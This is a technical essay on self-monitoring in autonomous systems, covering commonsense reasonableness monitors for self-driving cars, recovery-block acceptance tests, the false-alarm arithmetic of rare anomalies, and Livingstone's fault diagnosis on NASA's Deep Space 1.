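# Self-monitoring in autonomous systems: combining commonsense reasoning and machine learning to judge whether decisions are reasonable

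## What it means for a machine to judge its own decisions

In a self-monitoring autonomous system, a process called the monitor watches the inputs, outputs or behaviour of a component or the whole machine, and reports when they look wrong. The component or machine it watches is the monitored system.

Suppose the camera software in a self-driving car reports that a mailbox is crossing the street. The software has not crashed, and it may give the label a high confidence score. But anyone who knows that mailboxes don't move on their own can doubt the report without seeing the street. *Anomaly Detection Through Explanations* (Gilpin, 2020), an MIT doctoral thesis, uses this example to introduce the reasonableness monitor, a program that judges another component's output against rules and commonsense knowledge and gives reasons for its verdict. Commonsense knowledge here means everyday facts that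 people seldom state.

The mailbox report is a component failure, an error that an engineer can trace to one part. A system failure is a harmful result of how parts work together, and it can happen even when each part seems to work. The camera software may detect an obstacle and the brakes may work, but the car can still hit the obstacle if the software between them discards the detection. Gilpin attributes such failures to poor communication. A vision system outputs labels such as "bicycle" while other sensors output low-level logs, and the parts have no common language for settling disagreements. In *Reasonableness Monitors*, Gilpin (2018) had earlier proposed that each part of a machine should be able to explain what its neighbours are doing, given the goal they share. If it cannot, that is evidence that a part has failed or been subverted, or that communication has broken down.

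### Rare inputs and strange situations

A statistical anomaly is an input or behaviour that is rare compared with recorded normal data. The usual detection methods group similar data points and flag any point that lies far from every group. Such a detector could flag a camera frame overexposed by low sun because almost no recorded frames have similar pixel values, even though the road ahead may be ordinary.

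A semantic anomaly is a situation with familiar objects but an unusual meaning. *A Semantic Observer Layer for Autonomous Vehicles* (Runwal, Gajare and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a truck transporting traffic lights. Camera software can label both the truck and the lights correctly, but the vehicle would be wrong to obey the lights.

An experiment in the same paper shows how much the two ideas differ. Runwal and colleagues trained a pixel-based detector, FCDD, to separate photographs of damaged roads from photographs of clean ones, and it did so almost perfectly. But the two sets of photographs came from different collections, taken with different cameras in different places, and the researchers concluded that the detector had largely learned to distinguish the collections. It also gave high anomaly scores to ordinary lane markings. Where recorded data are scarce, engineers can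 instead compare a machine's symptoms with an expert's model of how it should work.

### What counts as reasonable

"Reasonable" can mean several things. Most plainly, it means physically possible, which rules out the walking mailbox and, in another of Gilpin's examples, an elephant in the sky. It can also mean consistent with other evidence. A vision system that labels one object a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object all at once is inconsistent, whatever the object is. A planned move can be possible and consistent but still unlawful, such as driving through a red light. A scene can also break no physical or traffic law and still contain something out of place, like a sofa in the fast lane.

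These standards can conflict. A driver who creeps over the stop line at a red light to let an ambulance through breaks a rule but does what the situation calls for. Traffic rules therefore work better in a monitor as defaults, which apply unless the monitor has information about an exception. For example, a car should stop at a red light unless a police officer is waving it on.

The monitor checks whether a report is reasonable, not whether it is true. If the camera software mistakes a signpost for a pedestrian waiting at the kerb, its report is reasonable but false. If two workers are wheeling a mailbox across the street on a trolley, a report that a mailbox is crossing the street is correct, but a monitor with a rule that mailboxes stay put will reject it. An alarm therefore justifies only caution or a second look.

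### The four parts of a monitor

Every monitor needs an observation, an expectation, a comparison and a response. A check on the longitude that flight-control software computes has all four in a single line. The observation is the new longitude, L₃. The expectation is that the aircraft will move about as far as it did in the previous interval, so L₃ should lie near L₂ + (L₂ − L₁). The comparison uses a threshold K, which an engineer chooses:

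|L₃ − (2L₂ − L₁)| ≤ K

If the last two longitudes were 10.00 and 10.02 degrees, the next value should be about 10.04. With K at 0.01, a computed value of 14 fails the check, and the system might discard it and recalculate by another method. A value of 10.035 passes, even if the aircraft is really at 10.04.

The monitor that Runwal and colleagues propose has the same parts, but their contents are very different. For video, the observation is five frames spread over five seconds. The expectations include a drivable road free of unexpected objects, traffic lights whose state makes sense for the junction, signs that stay still, and road users whose behaviour is compatible with the traffic rules. A vision-language model, which takes images and text and answers in text, makes the comparison and outputs one word, normal or anomaly. The response to an anomaly is a fallback, the safe action that follows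 an alarm. A fallback can be slowing or stopping, but in this design it is handing control to a separate fail-safe system.

This monitor would run once or twice a second beside the main control loop, outside the critical path. Runwal and colleagues argue that half a second per judgement, though slow for a component that steers, is fast enough here because semantic anomalies develop over seconds. They have so far tested the model's answers on public images and video, but not the handover in a moving car. The one-word answer also doesn't indicate severity, so a pothole and a person lying in the road would trigger the same response.

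Commonsense knowledge shapes the expectation. Engineers can write this knowledge by hand as rules, which are easy to inspect but don't cover anything their writers did not foresee. They can also use a knowledge base, a stored collection of everyday facts, such as ConceptNet, which Gilpin uses. A knowledge base covers far more objects, but a program still has to pick out the facts relevant to the case. A third option is a language model, which learns many such facts in training without anyone listing them.

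The difficulty with the language model is that nobody can inspect its expectations. Runwal and colleagues define their constraints in formal notation, but in the sample prompt they print, they ask only whether the scene "violates normal driving expectations", so the model has to rely on its training for what counts as normal. The wording of the prompt also mattered a good deal. On still images, their shortest prompts produced no usable answers.

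Learned models also turn raw pixel values into labels such as "mailbox" and "crossing" before any reasoning begins, because a rule about mailboxes cannot apply to pixels. Neural networks are much better at this than hand-written rules, which is the main reason for combining the two.

Many monitors see only the outputs of the monitored system, often because little else is available. Gilpin notes that some subsystems, including deep neural networks, are so opaque that there may be no way to explain their behaviour, so the reasonableness monitor works on their outputs. Even when a program's inner workings are accessible, a check that relies on them may repeat the program's mistakes. Hecht wrote in *Fault-Tolerant Software for Real-Time Applications* (1976) that error detection must be as independent as possible of the software it protects.

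### Reasonableness tests in the 1970s

Hecht was applying an idea from the University of Newcastle upon Tyne to navigation and attitude control. *A Program Structure for Error Detection and Recovery* (Horning, Lauer and colleagues, 1974) had described how to build programs that could detect their own errors and restart from a saved state. Randell (1978) explains in *System Structure for Software Fault Tolerance* that the aim is to cope with design errors that remain in the software, as well as occasional hardware malfunctions. Engineers already duplicated hardware to protect against wear, but duplication does not protect against design errors, because a second copy of a faulty program has the same fault.

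The Newcastle structure is the recovery block. Melliar-Smith (1983), one of its originators, describes it in *Development of Software Fault-Tolerance Techniques*, a report for NASA. The computer runs a primary version of a routine and applies an acceptance test to the results. If they pass, the program continues. If they fail, or if the routine runs out of time or tries to divide by zero, the computer restores the earlier state and runs an alternate version, usually a slower and simpler one. If every alternate fails, the block reports failure to the program that called it. The test checks only variables available to the calling program, because the alternates differ internally and their internal variables have no meaning after they finish.

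Some acceptance tests are nearly conclusive. In *A Survey of Software Fault Tolerance Techniques*, Smith gives the example of checking a square root by squaring the answer and seeing whether it matches the input to within a small tolerance. Other tests are looser and rely on known properties of the data, such as an acceptable range or rate of change. Engineers called these reasonableness tests, and the longitude check is one. *Design of self-checking software* extends checking from a program's data to its execution, to catch infinite loops and wrong branches.

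In Melliar-Smith's sorting example, a test checks that the sorted list is in order and that its sum is unchanged, which takes less computation than confirming that every original item is still there. This test can accept a wrong result. If the routine is given 5, 1 and 3 and returns 2, 3, 4, the list is in order and the sum is still 9. Melliar-Smith points out that wrongly accepted results are harder to find afterwards than wrongly rejected ones, because only rejections go into an error log that an engineer can investigate.

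The quality of the test mattered more than the number of backups. Melliar-Smith's probability model assumes that faults occur independently in the alternates and the test. Under that assumption, adding alternates beyond the second makes almost no difference to the rate of undetected errors, while the test's chance of missing an error has a large effect. Smith reports an experiment by Scott in which recovery blocks beat the best single program once the acceptance test was more than 75% reliable.

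Modern monitors still use this scheme, but in harder cases than checking a square root, where squaring the answer takes little computation and exposes a mistake. No comparable operation reconstructs a street from the label "pedestrian at the kerb", so a monitor of a perception system has to rely on looser tests, and how often those tests err matters a great deal.

### How often an alarm is real

Three measures describe a monitor's errors. Recall is the share of real anomalies that the monitor flags. Specificity is the share of normal cases that it does not flag. Precision is the share of its alarms that are real anomalies.

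Accuracy, the share of all judgements that are right, can be very misleading. Runwal and colleagues tested their model on hazard-perception clips made for British learner drivers. Only 66 of the 246 judgements concerned a real hazard, so a monitor that never raised an alarm would have been 73% accurate. The model caught 51 of the 66 hazards with its weights at 16-bit precision, a recall of 77.3%, but its accuracy was 59.8%. When its weights were compressed to 4 bits, it caught only 7 hazards, yet its accuracy rose to 68.7% because it raised few alarms of any kind.

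Precision has a trap of its own, since it depends on how common anomalies are. Suppose 1 decision in 10,000 is anomalous, recall is 90%, and 1% of normal decisions raise alarms, so that specificity is 99%. In a million decisions:

| | Decisions | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Anomalous | 100 | 90 |
| Normal | 999,900 | 9,999 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 10,089 |

Precision is 90 divided by 10,089, or about 0.9%. More than 99 alarms in 100 are false, from a monitor that sounds rather good on paper. Better recall hardly helps: if the monitor caught all 100 anomalies, precision would still be just under 1%. For half the alarms to be real at 90% recall, specificity would have to reach about 99.99%. In general, if a is the share of decisions that are anomalous,

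precision = (recall × a) / (recall × a + (1 − specificity) × (1 − a))

If the monitor in this example made one judgement a second, it would raise about 36 false alarms an hour, and a real anomaly would occur slightly more than once every three hours.

The same arithmetic affects how to read the published results. On still images of roads, Runwal and colleagues report a precision of 82.8% and count their safety goal of 80% as met. But 79% of those images were anomalous, so a monitor that called every image an anomaly would have had a precision of 79%. Recall was 47.0% and specificity 62.4%. At those rates, on a road where 1 scene in 10,000 was anomalous, about 1 alarm in 8,000 would be real. Precision was 37.8% on the video clips, where 27% of the judgements concerned hazards. The still-image recall and specificity would give a precision of only about 31% at that share of hazards, so the lower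 precision on video doesn't show that the monitor performed worse there.

One remedy Runwal and colleagues suggest is to act only after several alarms in a row. Requiring two would cut a 1% false-alarm rate to 0.01% if false alarms were independent, but they probably aren't. In the video tests, each five-second window began two seconds after the last, so neighbouring windows shared three of their five frames, and a shadow that triggers one false alarm will probably trigger another. Waiting for confirmation also delays the response and can miss real anomalies that are visible only briefly. How much of that loss is tolerable depends on which error does more harm, and the paper gives mixed answers. Runwal and colleagues argue that needless handovers are more disruptive than missed detections that the main driving system can handle, but their hazard analysis, under the vehicle-safety standard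 ISO 26262, puts an undetected hazard in the most severe class, D, and a needless handover in class B.

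## A spacecraft that diagnosed its own faults

An acceptance test can reject a bad result, but it doesn't identify the part that produced it. A monitor can also identify the faulty part if engineers can describe how each part of the machine should behave. NASA tested this approach in May 1999 on Deep Space 1, a spacecraft launched the previous October to try out new technologies. For about 35 hours in total, a set of programs called the Remote Agent controlled some of the spacecraft's systems, and one of those programs, Livingstone, diagnosed faults in the hardware.

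*Remote Agent Experiment* (Bernard, Dorais and colleagues, 2000) explains how the Remote Agent divided the work. A planner turned goals from the ground, such as running the engine for up to 12 hours, into a schedule of tasks. The executive broke the tasks into commands and sent them to the flight software. Livingstone received the same commands along with sensor readings, estimated the condition of each part, and proposed repairs for the executive to carry out.

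### Finding the fault in a circuit

Livingstone used consistency-based diagnosis, which looks for combinations of working and faulty parts that are compatible with the sensor readings. The standard example comes from de Kleer and Williams (1987), in *Diagnosing Multiple Faults*. Their circuit has three multipliers (M1, M2 and M3), two adders (A1 and A2), and five inputs: 3, 2, 2, 3 and 3. M1 multiplies the first and third inputs, M2 the second and fourth, and M3 the third and fifth. If every part works, the values are:

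| Part | Calculation | Expected output |
|---|---|---|
| M1 | 3 × 2 | X = 6 |
| M2 | 2 × 3 | Y = 6 |
| M3 | 2 × 3 | Z = 6 |
| A1 | X + Y | F = 12 |
| A2 | Y + Z | G = 12 |

An engineer measures the final outputs and finds that F is 10 and G is 12. The prediction that F would be 12 relied on M1, M2 and A1, so at least one of those three must be faulty. A set of parts that cannot all be working is called a conflict, and {A1, M1, M2} is the first one.

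A second conflict is harder to see because G has the value it should have. Suppose M1, M3, A1 and A2 work, and assume nothing about M2. M1 gives X = 6. Since F is 10, Y must be 4. M3 gives Z = 6, so G would be 4 + 6 = 10. But G is 12, so {A1, A2, M1, M3} is a conflict.

A diagnosis is a set of faulty parts that explains every conflict, which means it must contain at least one part from each. After the first conflict there are three candidates: A1 alone, M1 alone or M2 alone. A1 and M1 also belong to the second conflict, so they survive. M2 doesn't, so it needs a partner from the second conflict. Pairing it with A1 or M1 adds nothing, because either of those is already enough alone. That leaves four minimal diagnoses, meaning sets from which no part can be removed:

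{A1}, {M1}, {A2, M2}, {M2, M3}

M2 cannot be the only faulty component. If it put out 4 instead of 6, F would be 10 as observed, but G would also fall to 10 unless A2 or M3 were wrong by 2 in the other direction.

Any larger set that contains one of these four is also a possible diagnosis. With five parts there are 2⁵ = 32 combinations of working and faulty, and the two measurements rule out only five of them. De Kleer and Williams's program, the General Diagnostic Engine, therefore also uses the probability that each part fails. If every part independently has a 1% chance of being faulty, a particular single fault is 99 times as likely as a particular double fault that includes it, so A1 and M1 are the main suspects. The program then picks the measurement that will on average leave the least uncertainty, which it calculates as the entropy of the remaining diagnoses. In this example it picks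 X, the value between M1 and A1. If X is 4, M1 is faulty. If X is 6, A1 becomes the most likely fault.

The method needs a description of how each part works when it is healthy, but no list of the ways it can break. It also requires the equipment to be correctly designed, so that any difference between the model and the machine points to a broken part. This early version further required each part to behave consistently from one moment to the next, which excluded intermittent faults.

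### From circuits to spacecraft

Spacecraft parts change over time as valves open and switches close. *A Model-based Approach to Reactive Self-Configuring Systems* (Williams and Nayak, 1996) describes how Livingstone's model represented these changes by giving each part a set of modes. A valve, for instance, could be open, closed, stuck open or stuck closed, and in the closed mode nothing flowed through it. Commands moved a part between its normal modes, and failures moved it into faulty ones. The engineers assigned each failure a probability.

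The models used rough categories such as "high", "low" and "nominal" instead of exact numbers. Bernard and colleagues call them "common-sense" models, and they do contain common-sense knowledge, such as that a closed valve passes no fluid and a switch that is off carries no current. Williams and Nayak argue that using rough categories prevents false diagnoses, because small errors in an engineer's figures don't change the model's predictions.

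Suppose the executive sends a command to turn off a switch. Livingstone's model predicts that the current will fall to zero, but the sensor reads 0.3 amps. The command, the reading and the assumption that every part works now conflict. Livingstone looks for the most likely set of modes that removes the conflict. In that set, the switch might still be on, and the executive might then repeat the command.

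To rank the explanations, Livingstone used Bayes' rule. The probability of a failure F after an observation O is

P(F | O) ∝ P(O | F) × P(F)

If, according to the model, the failure would make the observation impossible, P(O | F) is 0 and Livingstone discards the explanation. If the failure would guarantee the observation, P(O | F) is 1, and the ranking depends only on how common the failure is. Williams and Nayak admit that estimating values between 0 and 1 is difficult and needs more research.

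A real spacecraft has far too many combinations of modes to test individually. Livingstone started with the most likely combination, and whenever one contradicted the readings, it identified the set of modes responsible and skipped every other combination that contained that set. In tests on a simulated spacecraft with 80 components, averaging 3.5 modes each, it checked only 4 to 16 combinations in each of seven failure scenarios. This took 1.5 to 5.5 seconds on a workstation of the time. Livingstone usually ended with two possible explanations rather than one, because spacecraft carry few sensors to save weight.

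Every model was incomplete, so the engineers gave most parts an "unknown" mode that was compatible with any behaviour. Livingstone could then conclude that a part had failed in a way nobody had foreseen, though it had no description of what the part would do next.

Livingstone used the same model to choose repairs. It searched for the command, such as a reset or a switch to a backup, that would restore what the executive needed using the fewest resources. If no repair worked, the executive put the spacecraft into a standby state and requested a new plan from the planner. If the Remote Agent took too long to resolve a fault, the spacecraft's ordinary fault-protection software could shut down the entire agent.

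### Four simulated faults

Nothing might have broken during the experiment, so the team fed the Remote Agent false readings that imitated four failures. NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which managed the mission, lists them in its press release *Remote Agent Experiment Meets All Objectives* (1999).

On 17 May the camera appeared to be stuck on. Attempts to switch it off failed, so the planner made a new plan that allowed for the power the camera would keep using. The other three faults came on 21 May. An electronics unit seemed to fail, and the Remote Agent restored it by reactivating it. Next a sensor gave a false reading, and Livingstone correctly identified the sensor as faulty, rather than the device it measured, because its model treated sensors as parts that can fail. If a switch sensor reads "off" while the current sensor shows that power is flowing, a broken switch sensor may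 be the simplest explanation.

The last simulated fault was a thruster that would not fire. According to Bernard and colleagues, Livingstone could infer from the spacecraft's drifting orientation that one of two valves had stuck closed, but not which one. That diagnosis was precise enough to choose a response, because switching to a control mode that used other thrusters would solve the problem in either case.

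The Remote Agent responded correctly all four times, according to JPL's technology page *Autonomous Remote Agent*. This is good evidence that the method could run on a flight computer and recognise faults that its model described, but much weaker evidence about unexpected faults. The team had designed the false readings to match failures already in the model, and had rehearsed the scenarios on the ground. Four faults are also too few to estimate recall, and the reports give no false-alarm rate.

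### The failure outside the model

The Remote Agent's own software caused an unexpected problem during the first run, which began at 11:04 a.m. California time on Monday 17 May. By about seven the next morning, the ground team could see that the Remote Agent had not switched off the ion engine as planned. Plan execution had stopped, although the spacecraft was in no danger and the rest of the Remote Agent seemed healthy. The team gathered information and ended the run with about 70% of its objectives complete.

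The cause was a deadlock, in which two tasks wait for each other forever. Havelund, Lowry and colleagues reconstruct the deadlock in *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*. One task in the executive kept a count of the events it had received from another task. Before going to sleep, it compared this count with the current total. If the total had changed, the task had a new event to handle; otherwise, it slept until the next event arrived.

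If an event arrived in the brief gap between the comparison and the sleep, the first task went to sleep anyway and missed it. The second task would send another event only after a signal from the first, so neither could continue. The programmers should have put the comparison and the sleep in a critical section, a stretch of code that other tasks cannot interrupt.

The fault had never appeared in more than 300 hours of system-level testing on the ground, because it depended on very unlucky timing. In 1997, Havelund and colleagues had found the same pattern in another part of the executive using a model checker, a tool that goes through the possible orders in which parallel tasks can run. The programmers wrote the faulty code after that check. After the deadlock, the researchers examined the executive again without knowing where the error was, and found it in a weekend.

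Livingstone didn't detect the deadlock because its model didn't include the executive's tasks. Bernard and colleagues list the parts it did include: switches, sensors, valves, thrusters, a propellant tank, the ion engine and the equipment that connected them. The planner did model some of the Remote Agent's own activities, but it used that model to schedule time for planning, not to look for faults.

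Livingstone could not have detected the deadlock from the engine's behaviour either. It based its predictions on the commands that the executive sent, and the executive never sent the command to stop. Livingstone's model therefore predicted that the engine would keep thrusting, which it did. The plan required the engine to stop, but the executive was responsible for comparing progress with the plan, and it had frozen.

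This kind of model can describe software as well as hardware. Williams and Nayak designed theirs for both, and the ion engine in Livingstone's model had a mode for a hung controller. Engineers could presumably have given the executive a similar mode and had Livingstone check for regular progress messages. That might have revealed that the plan had stalled, but not why, because Livingstone's model treated all parts as changing state together, in single steps, whereas the deadlock depended on which of two tasks acted first.

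A JPL press release quotes a Remote Agent scientist who credited the software with listing possible causes of the bug. According to the validation report, however, engineers made the diagnosis, using detailed messages from the spacecraft to rule out explanations, and had found the missing critical section by late Tuesday afternoon. They wrote a correction, but the mission's managers decided not to send it because there was too little time to test it. The Remote Agent ran again for six hours on Friday with the error still in place and completed its remaining objectives.

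Friday's run exposed another weakness. As the ion engine was starting up, a message about its state was lost between the flight software and the Remote Agent, which made Livingstone's estimate of that state wrong. Nayak, Bernard and colleagues (1999) wrote soon afterwards, in *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment*, that the Remote Agent had been right to halt the start-up when no confirmation came. The later validation report puts more weight on the design. The team had known that a lost message could mislead the software. Resending the readings at intervals would have prevented the problem, but the team had considered doing so beyond the scope of the experiment. The error did no harm. Rayman noted in *Dr. Marc Rayman's Mission Log* that the Remote Agent had already started the engine earlier in the week, so the tests didn't need it on Friday.

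### Why a neural network is harder to diagnose

The experiment suggests that hand-written models can last well when the parts are simple. Bernard and colleagues report that Livingstone's models did not change for about a year and a half after April 1997, while work on the rest of the system continued. Gilpin and Kagal object in *A Self-Monitoring Framework for Opaque Machines* (2019) that Livingstone was not easy to adapt to other fields. NASA's engineers stressed that the reasoning program was reusable, and by 2000 they had scheduled an improved version for test flights on two other experimental vehicles. Both points can be true, because a new machine can use the same reasoning program, but someone has to write new models for it.

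Neural networks pose a more basic difficulty than the amount of work. An engineer can describe a healthy multiplier in one line. A healthy pedestrian detector outputs "pedestrian" whenever there is a pedestrian in the picture, but a monitor can't use that description unless it has its own way of finding pedestrians. Engineers need the network because they can't write a model that labels every image correctly.

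An exact copy of the network would not serve as the model either, because it would make the same mistakes. Comparing the two could reveal a damaged chip, but never a wrong label. Consistency-based diagnosis finds parts that have departed from their design, so it would miss both the network's wrong labels and the executive's deadlock, which come from faults in the design itself.

Gilpin and Kagal propose checking a network's output with a reasonableness monitor. Engineers may still know enough about what that output should look like to do this.

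## A monitor that asks whether a scene or a plan makes sense

Engineers can list things that don't happen on a street, such as a mailbox or a wall crossing it unaided, even if they have no model of how a working pedestrian detector behaves. Between 2018 and 2020, Gilpin and colleagues at MIT built several reasonableness monitors on this principle. Each one takes a description of a scene or a vehicle's planned action, labels it reasonable or unreasonable, and gives the reasons in a sentence or two. Because a monitor needs only the output of the system it checks, it can also be used with proprietary software.

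The monitors came out of a wider MIT project on vehicles that can explain their actions. Sussman and Kagal, in *The Car Can Explain!*, distinguish local monitors, which watch one subsystem, from monitors that watch several subsystems working on a shared task. Gilpin's first monitors were local, and work on joining several into one system came later. Gilpin (2019), in *Monitoring Opaque Learning Systems*, defines "reasonable" narrowly, as following a set of commonsense rules. The rules for a scene cover which kinds of things can do what, and the rules for a driving plan are the rules of the road.

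### From a sentence to a verdict

The first version reads an English sentence like one an image-captioning network might produce. A standard language tool labels each word's part of speech, and a set of patterns groups the words into phrases. From "a mailbox crosses the street", the program extracts the actor ("a mailbox"), the verb ("cross") and the phrase after it ("the street").

English has too many verbs to write rules for each, so the monitor reduces every verb to one of a few basic acts. These acts come from conceptual dependency, the AI researcher Roger Schank's 1972 theory, which represents the meaning of sentences with a small set of primitive acts that do not depend on any particular language. Gilpin used only Schank's six physical acts, because captions seldom describe what people think. Gilpin also combined two of the six, moving a part of the body and changing location, into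 a single act called MOVE.

To match a verb with an act, the program uses ConceptNet, a free network of everyday facts. Its nodes are words and short phrases, and its links state relations between them, such as "dog IsA animal". Gilpin chose a few anchor words for each act:

| Act | Meaning | Anchor words |
|---|---|---|
| MOVE | Change location, or move part of the body | move, action, go |
| PROPEL | Apply a force to something, or strike it | propel, hit |
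| GRASP | Take hold of something | grasp, grab |
| INGEST | Take something inside | eat, drink, ingest |
| EXPEL | Force something out | expel |

The program follows IsA links from the verb until it reaches an anchor word, and picks the act whose anchor is the fewest links away. The choice of anchors depended partly on ConceptNet's coverage. "Ingest" has very few links, for instance, so the program identifies that act mainly through "eat" and "drink". Gilpin couldn't find anchors that reliably separated the two movement acts, and so had to merge them.

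ConceptNet was a practical choice. Cyc, a much older knowledge base, also contains commonsense rules, but Gilpin and Ilievski note in *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning in the Traffic Domain* that it is proprietary and that its concepts are hard to connect to real situations.

The program then sorts the nouns into broad categories, again by following IsA links. A table of constraints lists what each category can do and what can happen to it. These are the main entries:

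| Category | Acts it can perform | Acts it can undergo |
|---|---|---|
| Person | All five | GRASP, MOVE, PROPEL |
| Animal | All five | GRASP, INGEST, MOVE, PROPEL |
| Vehicle | All five | MOVE, PROPEL |
| Plant | None | GRASP, INGEST, MOVE, PROPEL |
| Object | GRASP | GRASP, INGEST, MOVE, PROPEL |
| Weather | PROPEL | None |
| Place | None | None |

"Cross" leads to MOVE, and a mailbox is an object. Objects can't perform MOVE, so the program finds a contradiction and judges the sentence unreasonable. Its explanation states the constraint that failed. For a similar sentence about a laptop, the explanation is "A laptop is an object that cannot move on its own." The second noun can also cause the failure. In "a man pushes the wind", a person can perform PROPEL, but wind can't undergo it.

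Suppose the sentence is "a mailbox crosses the street in a hurricane". The program stores "in a hurricane" as context and checks whether it could make the sentence reasonable. A hurricane is an outside force that can push things, so the program changes the act from MOVE to PROPEL. Weather can perform PROPEL and objects can undergo it, so the program now judges the sentence reasonable. In effect, the monitor treats the hurricane as an exception to a default rule that mailboxes stay put.

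Gilpin wrote the main exceptions by hand, in a short list of extreme conditions: hurricanes, earthquakes, tornadoes and floods. A mailbox on a trolley would probably still cause a false alarm. The categories are also very coarse. In the table, a vehicle can perform INGEST and a plant can undergo it. That may make sense for a car taking in fuel, but "a truck eats an apple" would also pass.

### Triples and driving rules

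Gilpin and Kagal then rebuilt the monitor in standard formats, so that engineers could apply it to another machine by supplying new data and new rules. The machine's log must be written in the Resource Description Framework (RDF), a web standard that represents data as triples of a subject, a predicate and an object. For "a wall crossing the street", one triple records that the actor is "a wall" and another that the verb is "cross".

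A planner's log contains the vehicle's previous state, its planned next state, and factors that affect the decision, such as traffic lights, pedestrians and weather. For these logs, Gilpin added acts specific to driving, such as yielding, turning and stopping.

The rules are written in AIR, a language that works on RDF triples. An AIR rule has a condition, a conclusion to draw if the condition holds, and optionally another to draw if it doesn't. Each conclusion can have a short description in English. When the AIR reasoner applies the rules, it records which facts and rules led to each conclusion, and a small program turns that record into an explanation.

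Suppose the log contains a triple placing a pedestrian in the car's path, and the car's planned action is to move. The pedestrian rule fires, with the description "Pedestrian detected", and marks the car as not complying with the safe-driving policy. The final explanation is "Since there is a pedestrian in the road, move is unreasonable."

Gilpin's thesis prints this rule twice, with opposite conclusions. The appendix version is correct. In the main text, the car is compliant when a pedestrian is in its path and non-compliant when the road is empty. A reader who knows the intended meaning can spot the error in a few seconds, which is the great advantage of written rules over a network's weights. But the two versions are equally valid as logic, so someone has to read the rules to catch such errors.

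To get the driving rules, Gilpin wrote a script that searched the Massachusetts driver's manual for sentences containing "if", "then", "else" or "because". It produced 221 rules, which Gilpin cut to 90. Engineers can replace the rules to suit a different place. For example, Massachusetts law allows a right turn at a red light, but most intersections in greater Boston prohibit it.

Ortiz Barbosa, Gilpin and Cardenas, in *Semi-Automated Synthesis of Driving Rules*, later applied a similar method to 16 manuals from the United States and Australia and extracted 709 rules. They searched for keywords and accepted that this would miss some rules, because looser searches would produce many false ones. For example, the program would skip a sentence like "Never pass a stopped school bus" because it contains no keyword.

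The program can also divide a sentence in the wrong place. It splits sentences at punctuation marks and, if there are more than two pieces, takes the first as the condition. It would turn "Slow down, stay in your lane, and pull over if the road floods" into a rule whose condition is "slow down". Ortiz Barbosa and colleagues therefore checked the rules by hand and refined a subset.

Some of the extracted sentences are more useful for explaining an anomaly than for detecting one. According to one manual, wind can make a vehicle jackknife if it is pulling a trailer. If a vehicle jackknifes, a monitor can check for a trailer and, if there isn't one, treat the event as a possible fault or attack.

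### Eighteen errors in a hundred scenes

Gilpin had no working vehicle to test the monitor on, so the tests used two sets of written cases that Gilpin created, drawing on interviews with potential customers. The first set covered driving plans and had 24 cases, one for each combination of traffic light (red, yellow, green or no light), action (go forward, turn or stop) and the presence or absence of a pedestrian. The monitor judged all 24 correctly.

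That result mainly confirms that the rules did what Gilpin meant them to do. Gilpin supplied both the rules and the correct answers, and the 24 cases covered every combination of a few facts but left out others that matter on a road. For example, one of the monitor's explanations is that a yellow light means "stop if safe", which is inconsistent with going. But a driver with a lorry close behind may not be able to stop safely, and none of the cases included the traffic behind the car.

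The second set had 100 scene descriptions, half reasonable and half unreasonable, and the monitor judged 82 correctly. Gilpin traced each of the 18 errors to its source:

| Source of error | Reasonable scenes rejected | Unreasonable scenes accepted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConceptNet | 8 | 6 | 14 |
| Parser | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Total | 10 | 8 | 18 |

The monitor therefore caught 42 of the 50 unreasonable scenes, a recall of 84%, and accepted 40 of the 50 reasonable ones, a specificity of 80%. Of its 52 alarms, 42 were correct, a precision of about 81%, but precision was that high only because half the scenes were unreasonable. If 1 description in 10,000 were unreasonable, about 1 alarm in 2,400 would be correct.

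A perfect parser would have raised the score to 86 at most. The knowledge base was the bigger problem. For example, given "a hamburger crossing the street", the monitor labeled the scene reasonable, with the explanation "A hamburger is an animal that can move on its own."

ConceptNet contained the links "hamburger IsA food" and "food IsA animal", and the program had followed one after the other. Gilpin describes the reasoning as sound and the judgement as wrong. A logician would call the argument valid rather than sound, because the conclusion follows from the premises but one premise is false. Food is not a kind of animal, though some animals are food. A chain of IsA links is reliable only if each link holds for every member of the class, and the program does not check this.

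One bad link can also cause many errors. If food counts as an animal, the monitor would judge it reasonable for soup or a sandwich to cross the street too. Gilpin's published code can misclassify a noun phrase even before it consults ConceptNet, because it first checks whether the phrase contains the name of a category. It would therefore class an animal cracker as an animal.

Gaps in the knowledge base cause the opposite error. If the program can't find a link between a noun and any of the permitted categories, it treats the gap as a contradiction and rejects the sentence. The monitor would reject a correct report of a new kind of scooter crossing the road if ConceptNet had no suitable link for it. Gilpin doesn't list the eight reasonable scenes that ConceptNet caused the monitor to reject, but missing links could explain some of those rejections.

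### When a convincing explanation is wrong

Gilpin also recruited 100 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to rate 40 of the monitor's explanations from 1 ("not convincing") to 5 ("very convincing"). Half of the explanations were about scenes and half about driving plans, with equal numbers of "reasonable" and "unreasonable" verdicts. The mean rating was 3.94. People found explanations of "reasonable" verdicts slightly more convincing than those of "unreasonable" ones, but the difference was not statistically significant.

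These ratings measure how persuasive the explanations are. Gilpin breaks them down by subject and by verdict, but not by whether the verdict was correct, so they can't show whether people noticed the monitor's mistakes.

A convincing explanation of a wrong verdict is worse than no explanation for a safety driver with a second to react, because it gives the driver a reason to ignore a justified doubt. An engineer with time to investigate can find the explanation very useful, but mostly when it is unconvincing. Anyone who reads that a hamburger is an animal knows which fact to check. The flaw in the yellow light explanation is harder to spot, because the explanation quotes a real driving rule, including the words "if safe", but its conclusion leaves out that condition.

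A better test would mix correct and incorrect verdicts and measure how often the explanations helped people tell them apart. Gilpin suggests a similar test at the end of the thesis, using tasks that people can complete only with the help of explanations, such as finding the cause of a software bug in conversation with the program.

Gilpin also warns that an explanation can sound reasonable even though the system used unreasonable rules to reach its decision. AIR gives some protection because its explanation comes from a record of the rules the monitor actually applied. But that record doesn't show how the captioning network arrived at "a mailbox crosses the street", so it can't help an engineer repair the network.

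### Captions that are plausible but false

Gilpin did not test the monitor on captions from a real network, and expected those captions to be a harder problem. The hand-written test set is full of absurd sentences, but captions from networks often describe ordinary scenes that don't match the picture. The monitor would accept "a woman rides a bicycle across the road" even if she were pushing the bicycle, although the difference affects how soon the car must brake.

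Improving ConceptNet wouldn't fix this, because the sentence breaks no commonsense rule. The monitor would have to compare the caption with the picture or with another sensor. Gilpin calls this kind of monitoring "much harder to enforce". The 84% recall therefore applies only to absurd descriptions. Gilpin chose how many of those to include, so the test can't show what share of a real network's errors are absurd.

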